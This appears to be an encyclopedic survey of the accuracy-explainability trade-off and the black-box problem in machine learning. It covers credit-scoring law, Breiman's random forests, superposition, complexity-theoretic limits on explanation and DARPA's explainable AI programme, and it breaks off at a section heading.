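# The accuracy-explainability trade-off and the black-box problem in machine learning

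## What accuracy, explanation and "black box" mean

In machine learning, people supply examples and a general learning procedure, which uses the examples to produce a model. The model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even when they can inspect every number in it. A model's explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why it gave an output. Many of the most accurate models are black boxes, and a common explanation in the field is the accuracy-explainability trade-off, the claim that raising either a model's accuracy or its explainability lowers the other. Statisticians, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far this claim holds and what it implies for decisions that affect people.

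In one such decision, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the firm had reached this rating. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, the information she received, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment the operator had acted on.

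The dispute reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that EU data protection law entitles a person in CK's position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed the scoring formula among the things the firm should hand over. The Court of Justice considered that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be a sufficient explanation by itself, since an ordinary person could not understand either. It suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

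### Models, parameters and accuracy

A small credit model is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from three facts about an applicant:

z = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × years at current address + b₃ × missed payments

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This form is called logistic regression, and the four numbers b₀ to b₃ are its parameters. The lender chooses the form, and training sets the parameters. A program starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's predictions with what past borrowers did, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. A trained model is the form together with the final values. A large language model is a trained model in the same sense, with billions of parameters instead of four.

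Accuracy is how well a model predicts data that was not used to train it. A model with enough parameters can fit random quirks in its training data along with the real patterns, and then do badly on new data, which statisticians call overfitting. The usual safeguard is to set some data aside for testing. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described a project from his years as a consultant, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a cheap laboratory measurement. He used 25,000 compounds of known structure for training and another 5,000 for testing. The final model was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without it. An earlier project, to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels from more than 450 weather variables, used five years of data for training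 and the next two for testing. It failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

Breiman had good reason to give the chlorine result for both groups. If only one compound in twenty contained chlorine, a model that always answered "no chlorine" would be useless despite being right 95% of the time. Researchers who study rare outcomes, such as loan defaults or diseases, therefore often prefer a score called AUC ("area under the curve"). Most models produce a number, such as a probability of default, and the user chooses the cut-off above which to act. At each cut-off, the model correctly flags some share of the true cases and wrongly flags some share of the others. Plotting the first share against the second for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and AUC is the area beneath it.

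AUC is easier to interpret as the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Coin-flipping gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1.00. With three borrowers who defaulted and four who repaid, there are twelve pairs to compare. If the model ranks eleven of them correctly, its AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. AUC measures only ranking. If borrowers' true risks are a few per cent, a model that doubles every one of them has the same AUC as a model that estimates them correctly, but a lender who used the doubled risks to set interest rates would overcharge everyone.

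### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) that people call algorithms opaque for three reasons. The first is secrecy, where a company or state knows how its system works but does not disclose it. The second is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code or equations even when somebody publishes them. The third is scale, because a model may have so many parameters, combining in so many ways, that nobody, including the people who built it, can trace how it reaches an answer.

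CK's first obstacle was secrecy. The Vienna court's expert wanted the firm to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. That list suggests a scoring scheme that a specialist could have checked with a calculator. Courts can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, and the Court of Justice came close to that when it ruled that a firm claiming trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Lack of training can also be remedied, for example by having an expert patiently explain the system.

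Neither remedy addresses scale, the source of opacity that makes the black-box problem particular to machine learning. A skilled engineer may spend a year studying every published parameter of a large model and still be unable to say why it gave one answer and not another. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical literature, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce particular outputs, or why some models do so well on new data. His leading example of success is AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins, a large fraction of them very accurately as far as comparisons with data can show. Commercial systems usually combine several sources of opacity. A bank's customer may face a secret model that she could not understand even if she had it, and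 that the bank's own staff cannot understand either.

### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and fidelity

There are two ways to make a model's behaviour understandable. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that a person can read how it reaches each output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes such models as themselves the explanation. The logistic regression above is one example. Another is a decision tree, a branching series of questions, each about one fact, that ends in a prediction.

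An interpretable model lets people see how it gets from input to output, which is different from seeing what causes the outcome in the world. Breiman once grew a large decision tree to find out why criminal cases in Colorado took so long to get from arraignment to sentencing, and showed it to the state's judges. One branch separated off District N, where delays were longer. Afterward he overheard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had read the branch correctly but inferred a cause from it. The tree showed only that cases in District N took longer, and a staff shortage would have produced the same branch.

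The other way is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Phillips and colleagues note that many of these methods need no knowledge of how the model works internally, as long as someone can choose its inputs and record its outputs. The Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case works this way. An analyst could change her age or address, rerun the model, and report which changes would have turned the refusal into an acceptance.

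A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. Phillips and colleagues call this "explanation accuracy" and distinguish it from "decision accuracy", because each can occur without the other. If a model refuses a reliable borrower because of an old address, an explanation that cites the address has high fidelity even though the decision was a mistake. A model might also rightly refuse an applicant because of a postcode, while the explanation falsely cites low income. The explanation CK received seems to have had low fidelity, if the Vienna court read it correctly, because it pointed to a different result from the real assessment. Fidelity can also conflict with ease of understanding. A full account of the calculation may be exact but mean nothing to the customer, while a two-line summary that she can follow will leave things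 out.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global explanation accounts for how the whole model behaves. CK needed a local explanation, whereas a regulator who suspects that a lender discriminates by sex needs a global one. Logistic regression supplies both, because its parameters are the same for every applicant, and multiplying them by one applicant's figures shows what drove that applicant's score. In more complicated models, the effect of a factor can vary between applicants. A missed payment may lead to one application being rejected and make almost no difference to the next, so an accurate local explanation of the first decision is a poor guide to the second.

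Researchers disagree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. David Broniatowski, a co-author of the NIST report, draws on psychology and treats interpretability and explainability as distinct requirements. Others use "interpretable" for models that people can read and "explainable" for black boxes that come with a post-hoc explanation. Miller's (2018) survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the two words as synonyms. It adopts Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". A system can be made easier to understand in this sense by having it explain its decisions or make decisions that are easier to understand in the first place. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which argues that a decision was good without necessarily describing how the system made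 it. For example, a lender might justify rejecting an applicant by saying that its model is right nine times in ten, but this doesn't explain why the model rejected that applicant.

This definition makes explainability depend on the observer, so a model that its engineer understands well may baffle a loan officer. Accuracy does not vary in this way, because two people who run the same model on the same test set and compute the same score will get the same number. Anyone who claims that explainability falls as accuracy rises is therefore comparing a well-defined quantity with something that varies between observers.

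### From expert systems to Breiman's two cultures

Early AI programs did not have this difficulty. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on if-then rules that programmers wrote with specialists' help. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, would list the organisms it suspected, attach a weight to each, and cite the number of the rule behind the conclusion. When it asked for information, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would look up the rule it was working on and print what that rule would let it conclude. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues took the view that both specialists and non-specialists would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions.

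Such a trace had high fidelity because it recorded the rules that the program had used, but it explained less than it seemed to. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the links between findings and diagnoses condense a deeper understanding of disease, and that only this understanding can support them. The trace could show a doctor which rule applied, but not why the rule held.

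Learned models took away even the trace, because no specialist had written any rules to print. Breiman's 2001 essay described how far statisticians had split over whether this mattered. Members of what he called the data modelling culture, by his estimate 98% of the profession, assume a particular form for the process that generated the data, estimate its parameters, and draw conclusions from them. The small algorithmic culture, to which he belonged, treats that process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on a test set. (The black box in his essay is nature itself, and the model is an attempt to imitate it. Later writers moved the phrase to the model.)

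In prediction, Breiman wrote, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict", a claim that the American defence research agency DARPA later drew as a graph. His evidence came from decision trees and random forests. A random forest consists of perhaps a hundred trees, each grown with an element of chance, for instance by allowing only a few randomly chosen variables to compete at each branching. A new case goes down every tree, and the prediction with the most votes wins. Breiman compared the share of test cases that single trees and forests got wrong:

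| Data set | Input variables | Single tree, error (%) | Random forest, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 9 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 35 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can usefully read all the branches behind a vote among a hundred trees.

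The forest was more accurate than the single tree on every one of these data sets, but the margins varied widely. It removed almost two thirds of the errors on the handwritten digits and improved on the single tree by about one percentage point on the diabetes data. The number of variables does not explain the difference, because the forest gained more than eight points on the glass data, which have nine variables, only one more than the diabetes data. The comparison is narrower than the conclusion Breiman drew from it, because it tests forests only against single trees, which he rated as good but not excellent predictors. It does not show how well the best possible readable model for each problem would have done.

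Breiman thought people could choose accuracy and still seek understanding. He advised finding the most accurate predictor first and then trying to work out why it succeeds. He reasoned that people will draw the wrong conclusions about nature from a model that imitates it poorly, however easy the model is to understand.

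## How large models become accurate in ways that are hard to summarise

Breiman's advice to predict first and understand afterwards became much harder to follow once deep neural networks were the best predictors for images and text. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with each layer working on the output of the one before, and a deep network has many layers. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

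### Features that nobody chose

In the credit example, the lender chose inputs with obvious meanings, namely income, years at current address and missed payments. A photograph reaches the computer as a grid of red, green and blue brightness values, which mean little individually. For decades, researchers therefore designed features by hand. These were properties of the image that a program could calculate and a simpler model could then use. Two popular kinds, SIFT and HOG, record how strongly edges run in each direction within each block of the picture. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) noted that people could interpret these features intuitively but understood little about what the layers of a deep network encode.

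Many researchers thought the difficulty of summarising how neural networks work was a good reason to avoid them. A leading computer vision conference once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that its neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe the rejection in a prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), the paper whose network, AlexNet, changed researchers' minds.

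AlexNet took in raw pixel values. Its first layer had 96 filters, and each covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which gave it 363 weights. The program moved each filter across the image and recorded how strongly every patch matched it. Four more layers of filters processed those records, and three further layers turned the result into a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Nobody specified what any filter should detect. Training set the weights much as it does for the credit model, but with 60 million parameters instead of four, and the program went through 1.2 million labelled photographs many times.

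AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses omitted the correct label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate on this measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, and puts the rate for a trained human at about 5%.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, suggest that hand-made features fell short because designers have to define them in terms of pixels, or of the fragments of text that a language model reads, whereas people reason at a higher level. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but nobody can write down how to do it using brightness values. This gap gives learned features their advantage, but it also leaves people without a ready description of what the network has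 learned.

### Superposition

Some units in a network detect one recognisable thing, but many do not, so researchers cannot simply go through the network and label each unit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and proper names. A single concept can also be spread over several units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with a network that has only two units for colour, where red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1) and purple is (1, 1). Purple has no unit of its own, and anyone who looks only at the first unit cannot tell purple from red.

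A network can represent more features than it has units by having features share units, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs. Suppose that a single unit records two features, "mentions a dog" and "is written in French". The first pushes the unit's value up to +1 and the second pushes it down to −1. A later layer can treat a positive value as "dog" and a negative value as "French". If both features are present, they cancel out and the later layer detects neither. But if each occurs independently in one text in a hundred, this happens in only one text in ten thousand.

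Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in small networks trained on artificial data with known features. They expected it to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns they had found. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, linked superposition to accuracy. A language model must distinguish more than 50,000 text fragments using at most a few thousand numbers, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. When many directions share a space, their average squared overlap is roughly one divided by the number of dimensions. If overlap causes most of the error, doubling a model's width should therefore halve that part of its error. Across four families of language models, the part of the error that depended on size was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91,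 close to the predicted power of 1. In the toy model, networks with stronger superposition also had lower error than others of the same width.

These results suggest that the packing that makes units hard to label also makes a network of a given size more accurate, but the evidence from real models is indirect. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that Liu's team treated text fragments as the features and examined only the models' final layer. Units with several meanings can also arise in networks with spare capacity, and nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained network comes from a lack of capacity. Researchers try to separate the mixed features with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

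Overlap may also make networks easier to attack. In ordinary use, few features are present at once and they rarely interfere, but someone who deliberately alters an input can activate many overlapping features together. In Elhage's toy networks, vulnerability to small, carefully chosen changes more than tripled as superposition developed. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a small artificial network in which such attacks stopped working once the network had as many dimensions as classes. They regard the role of superposition in the weaknesses of full-sized networks as unresolved.

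### Averaging many models

Averaging can make a prediction unreadable even when every model behind it is readable, and the mathematics is simple. Suppose that a lender trains decision trees on different samples of past borrowers and asks each for one applicant's probability of repayment. The answers will vary from tree to tree, with some variance s². Let ρ be the correlation between any two trees' answers. If the lender averages B trees, then

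variance of the average = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/B

The variance of the sum of the B answers contains s² once for each tree and ρs² once for each of the B(B − 1) ordered pairs of different trees. Dividing by B² gives the formula. With s² = 1, ρ = 0.3 and B = 100, the variance is 0.3 + 0.7/100 = 0.307, less than a third of a single tree's. More trees would barely help, because even infinitely many would leave 0.3. Reducing the correlation helps more. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred trees give 0.109. Random forests therefore add randomness to each tree, although averaging still does not remove mistakes that all the trees share.

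Neural networks also benefit from averaging. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) lists the 2012 results for AlexNet, where a single network had an error of 18.2% and an average of five had 16.4%. The winning entry, with an error of 15.3%, used seven networks, some of which had extra training data.

A loan officer can read any one of the lender's trees by following the applicant's answers from the first question to the prediction. She would have to follow a hundred such paths to explain the average, and many of them involve different questions and lead to different predictions. She could try to merge the trees into one, but merging two trees with 20 end points each can produce as many as 400 end points, and adding a third tree of the same size can bring the total to 8,000.

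### Interactions and the parity example

In logistic regression, an extra missed payment always changes z by the same amount. In a network, its effect can depend on everything else about the applicant. For example, a unit might compute a + b − 1 and output zero if the total is negative. Raising a from 0 to 1 then changes nothing when b is 0, but raises the output from 0 to 1 when b is 1. This is called an interaction, and a network with thousands of units in successive layers can build very complex ones. With 30 inputs, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three might interact, so even a complete list of these small interactions would be too long to read.

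An extreme case is parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of ten yes/no inputs are "yes". Changing any one input always changes the answer, but whether it changes from odd to even or the reverse depends on the other nine. If all 1,024 combinations are equally common, no single input helps predict the answer, because half of the combinations with a "yes" in any given position are odd and half are even. A least-squares fit that gave each input a separate effect would therefore set all ten effects to zero and always predict one half.

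A decision tree can solve the task only by testing all ten inputs, because the last one could still reverse the answer. It therefore needs a separate end point, or leaf, for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

A network with one layer of ten threshold units is much smaller. Each unit counts the "yes" inputs and outputs 1 if the count reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise. The first unit's threshold is one, the second's is two, and so on up to ten. A final unit adds the first output, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. With three "yes" inputs it gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, meaning odd, and with four it gets 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, meaning even. Each of the 11 units has ten weights and a threshold, so the network has 11 × 11 = 121 numbers.

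In English, the whole rule is "say whether the number of yeses is odd". The tree, the network and the sentence all describe the same function, so their lengths are a poor guide to how complicated it is. The sentence is short because English has a word for "odd", whereas a decision tree must spell out every case. A diagram whose branches could rejoin would need only 19 questions, because all that matters after each question is whether the count so far is odd or even. A model's readability depends on the vocabulary used to describe it as well as on its size. Someone given the network's 121 numbers without explanation might not notice that it counts the yeses, and training could produce a network that solves the task with much less orderly weights.

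Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that because human and machine concepts differ, people should invent words for machine concepts they lack and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. As a demonstration, they gave a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar distinction mathematically. It divides the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe the model's structure, which is objective, and the length needed to interpret its components, which depends on the reader.

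### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Computer scientists have tried to compare the interpretability of models precisely without defining human understanding. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) counts one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer questions about its models' decisions. The paper covers decision trees (including diagrams whose branches rejoin), linear models and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to combinations of models, such as random forests.

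In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method is fast for every model of that kind. "Harder" means the problem would probably remain difficult even for a computer that could instantly solve many of the "hard" problems.

| Question about a decision | Single tree | Linear model | Neural network | Forest |
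|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Can some set of at most k inputs settle it? | Hard | Fast | Harder | Harder |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The results largely support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks and forests. They don't show whether trees or linear models are easier to explain, since each does better on one of the questions. Barceló and colleagues also proved that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, provided that the weights are restricted and a further assumption about complexity holds.

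These theorems concern the worst case. A method that has to work for every possible network will be very slow on some of them, but the network a bank uses may not be one of those. For the parity network, anyone who knows what it computes can immediately say that changing one input always reverses the result and that it takes all ten inputs to determine it. The theorems also measure time relative to the size of the model, which favours trees, because a tree can be far larger than a network that computes the same function. Parity on 100 inputs takes a network of 10,201 numbers but a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, which is too large to store, let alone analyse quickly.

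Models whose explanations are easy to compute are not always the ones that people find easy to read. Bassan and colleagues found that explanations for a forest with only a few trees are fast to compute, whereas combining just two linear models makes the problem hard. Yet a person could comfortably read two linear models with five inputs each. Barceló and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the chosen questions, and they do not offer it as a definition of what people find understandable.

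### Limits from description length

Other theorems concern how short an explanation can be, however much computing time is available. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters but low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that takes the same inputs as the model and is meant to give the same outputs. He proves that if the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the explanation must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's program would also be a program for the model, which is impossible because it is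 shorter than the model's shortest program. For a model that answers yes or no, every substantially simpler explanation therefore gives the opposite answer on at least one input.

The theorem does not establish how often a simpler explanation must be wrong. One error in a billion inputs would satisfy it, and would matter to few customers. A short explanation can also be exactly right about a single decision. The theorem concerns the shortest program that computes the same function as the model, which may be far shorter than the model's list of parameters. For example, a huge network that computes parity still has a short and perfect explanation. AlexNet shows how misleading a parameter count can be. Each of its filter layers held no more than about 1% of the parameters, so nearly all of them were in the last three layers. Yet *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* found that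 removing two of those three raised the error only slightly. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, or therefore how much a particular model can be simplified.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add accuracy to the picture. Leaving out a small correction and a constant, their result is

average prediction loss + average length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

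Loss here is the number of bits needed to identify the correct output using the model's probabilities, so a better model has a lower loss. A computer can reproduce those probabilities from a completely faithful explanation. The explanation and the bits that identify the correct output therefore describe that output, so together they must be at least as long as its shortest description. If the task is complex and the model predicts well, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete fidelity and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for their purpose.

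The inequality is correct, but it restricts less than this conclusion suggests. The shortest description of an output is never much longer than the output itself, so for a yes/no credit decision the right-hand side is close to zero and the theorem permits a very short explanation. It restricts more when outputs are long, such as text or images. If the correct reply to a question has a complexity of 3,000 bits and the model's loss is 1,000 bits, a completely faithful account of the model's behaviour on that question needs at least about 2,000 bits, which is fewer than 300 characters of plain text. The real requirement could be much larger. Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that the conflict disappears if a short program can do the task well. They think this unlikely for language, given how poorly computers wrote before large models, but present it as a hypothesis that calculation cannot confirm.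 Their theorem covers only explanations with perfect fidelity, and leaves open how short an explanation could be if it were right 99% of the time.

### Accuracy that comes from spurious patterns

All this assumes that the extra accuracy of complicated models is real. Crook and colleagues think much of it is, and that it comes from patterns too complex for simple models to capture. They are responding to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who suspects that black-box models often rely on spurious patterns, which hold in the training data but reflect nothing lasting about the world.

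*Exploring Online Ad Images Using a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Approach* (2015) describes a well-known example in which Artem Khurshudov showed many image-recognition networks a picture of a leopard-print sofa, and they classified it as a cat. The likely reason is that in ordinary photo collections, leopard spots nearly always belong to an animal. If 99 out of 100 leopard-print images in a collection show cats, a network that relies on the spots will classify 99% of them correctly, but it will misclassify every leopard-print item in a furniture catalogue.

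This is harder to detect than overfitting, which shows up on a test set. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, the spots will be just as useful in both, and relying on this spurious pattern will raise the measured accuracy. The same can happen in science when researchers train models on simulated data. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that some proposed uses of machine learning in black hole imaging are risky mainly because they rely on simulations of hot plasma that are themselves biased and poorly understood. Testing the model on more output from the same simulations would not reveal the problem.

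Readable models can also pick up spurious patterns, but a person inspecting a decision tree could see that it was checking for leopard print. Finding the same flaw in AlexNet required someone to think of testing it on a picture of a leopard-print sofa. Spurious patterns weaken any comparison in which a black box beats a readable model by a percentage point or two on data from a single source, since the difference may vanish on data from elsewhere. They are less convincing as an explanation for the largest gains. Between 2010 and 2017 the winning ImageNet error fell by more than nine tenths across 1,000 categories, and a few associations like the one between spots and cats are unlikely to account for most of that.

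## DARPA's explainable AI programme, its assumption and its results

Fifteen years after Breiman described the conflict between accuracy and simplicity, DARPA drew it as a graph and planned a four-year research programme around it. David Gunning, the programme's first manager, presented the plan to prospective applicants in August 2016. He expected intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles to depend increasingly on software that could not explain its recommendations or indicate when it was likely to fail. The programme aimed to give these users, who do not build AI systems themselves, enough understanding to know when to trust a system and when to overrule it.

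### The graph

Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), include a chart with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. In the chart, deep learning has the highest accuracy and the lowest explainability. Decision trees have the lowest accuracy and the highest explainability, and other methods, such as random forests, lie in between.

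Gunning labelled the graph "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea rather than plotting measurements, and neither axis has a scale. Gunning and Aha reprinted it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) with "learning performance" on the vertical axis, and also called it notional. In *XAI* (2019), an article in *Science Robotics*, Gunning, Stefik and colleagues also called their version notional, and the only source they cited for it was an earlier set of Gunning's slides.

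The accompanying text became more cautious over time. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), stated that "there is an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. In 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be" one, and Gunning and colleagues wrote that there "may be inherent conflict". However, the example given for the claim became stronger. The 2016 call described the most explainable methods, such as decision trees, as often "less accurate", while both 2019 articles described them as often "the least accurate".

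Nobody could have used data to place the points on the horizontal axis, which shows explainability. Gunning and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had no common way to measure whether an explainable system was more intelligible to its users than an ordinary one. They also wrote that what counts as explainable depends on the field where a system is used, so it is odd to give each method one position for all fields. Barceló's complexity results also make the methods hard to rank, because trees are easier to explain than linear models on one question and harder on another. The vertical positions, which show accuracy, are also doubtful, because the random forest's lead over a single tree varied widely between Breiman's data sets.

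DARPA treated the trade-off as something research could overcome, and asked for methods that would make models more explainable "while maintaining a high level of learning performance". In effect, the graph described the methods available in 2016, none of which was high on both axes, and the agency wanted researchers to develop methods that were.

### Three ways to make a system explainable

DARPA suggested three strategies. The first, deep explanation, alters or adds to a deep network to make its features or answers easier to understand. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN and its university partners used this strategy in a system that answers questions about pictures. They matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those units are active, the system can report that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. This works only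 as far as units have a single recognisable meaning, and many do not because of superposition. DARPA also proposed training a second network to write explanations, much as networks caption photographs, without identifying the features the first network uses. These explanations might be fluent but have low fidelity.

One approach DARPA wanted was interpretable models, which learn a structure people can read. A team led by the University of California, Los Angeles, built a system that represents a scene as a graph of parts and their smaller parts, with links for time and cause. A user can see how the system combined the parts into an event and ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. But the graph takes its lowest-level features from deep networks. For example, a user might be able to follow how the system got from a hand and a kettle to "making tea", but not how it recognised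 the hand.

In model induction, researchers experiment on a finished model to infer a simpler, approximate one. DARPA's example was LIME, a method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers at the company Charles River Analytics also looked inside the model, searching a pedestrian-detection network for the ways it represented concepts that people had named. They then added and removed those concepts, recorded how the output changed, and built a causal model of each concept's effect. Users received the results as a narrative.

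The trade-off in the graph applies most directly to interpretable models, because replacing one kind of model with another can reduce accuracy. DARPA expected this, and called these models worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal". Model induction leaves the original model unchanged, so its accuracy cannot fall. But the simpler model used to explain it is only an approximation, so the explanation can lose fidelity, which the graph does not show.

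### How DARPA planned to test the systems

In May 2017, DARPA began funding eleven teams to build explainable systems. Each team was to combine specialists in machine learning with specialists in how people use computers. Gunning had expected to spend $800,000 to $2 million a year on each team, which would come to $35 million to $88 million for eleven teams over four years. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

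The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a model picks out items of interest from large collections of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which to pursue and which are false alarms. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle or game-playing program learns by trial and error, and an operator decides which future tasks to give it. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

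Gunning and Aha listed four conditions under which people would perform a task:

- with the explainable system, but without its explanations
- with the explainable system and an explanation of every decision
- with the explainable system and only some parts of its explanations
- with a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself, as a control

The design could separate the effect of explanations from the effect of changing the model, which people often confuse. The first two conditions use the same model, so any difference between them comes from the explanations. The first and last use different models and no explanations, so comparing them would show what the team had gained or lost by making its model explainable. This comparison would have tested the assumption behind the graph.

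The evaluators planned to ask users how clear and useful the explanations were. They would also test users' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system works, partly by asking them to predict what it would do next. Other measures would cover how well users performed the task and whether they trusted the system when, and only when, it deserved trust. An explanation that persuaded users to accept a wrong answer could get high ratings for clarity and still fail this last test. DARPA also listed users' ability to find and correct the system's errors as "extra credit", and thought this was beyond most machine-learning methods of the time.

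### What the user studies found

Matt Turek, who later ran the programme, summarised its results in 2021 in *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. He reported that about 12,700 people took part in the user studies. About 10,800 did an experiment without supervision, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

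Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

These findings imply that explaining an accurate system will usually bring a small average gain. Suppose that a system is right 95% of the time and its users normally follow its advice. If explanations help them catch half of its mistakes without leading them to reject any correct answers, their success rate rises from 95% to 97.5%. If explanations also lead them to reject 3% of the correct answers, their success rate falls to about 94.7%, slightly lower than without explanations.

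Turek's summary is hard to weigh because it omits effect sizes and the number of studies supporting each finding. The first finding concerns what people like, which DARPA had deliberately separated from how well they perform. Another is that people trusted a system much more when they could give it advice as well as receive explanations. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had tested this with self-driving software that accepted written rules, and Turek reports that the advice made driving safer and increased trust. The programme's stated aim was for people to learn when to trust the software, and an increase in trust alone would not show that they had.

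In another study, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images. To explain a decision, their system showed radiologists a few examples chosen to teach them how the model judged such images. The radiologists predicted the model's answer better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. This suggests they had learned something about the model beyond their medical knowledge. Turek does not report how well they predicted the model's answer without the examples, so it is unclear how much the examples helped.

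### Explaining a tank's decisions

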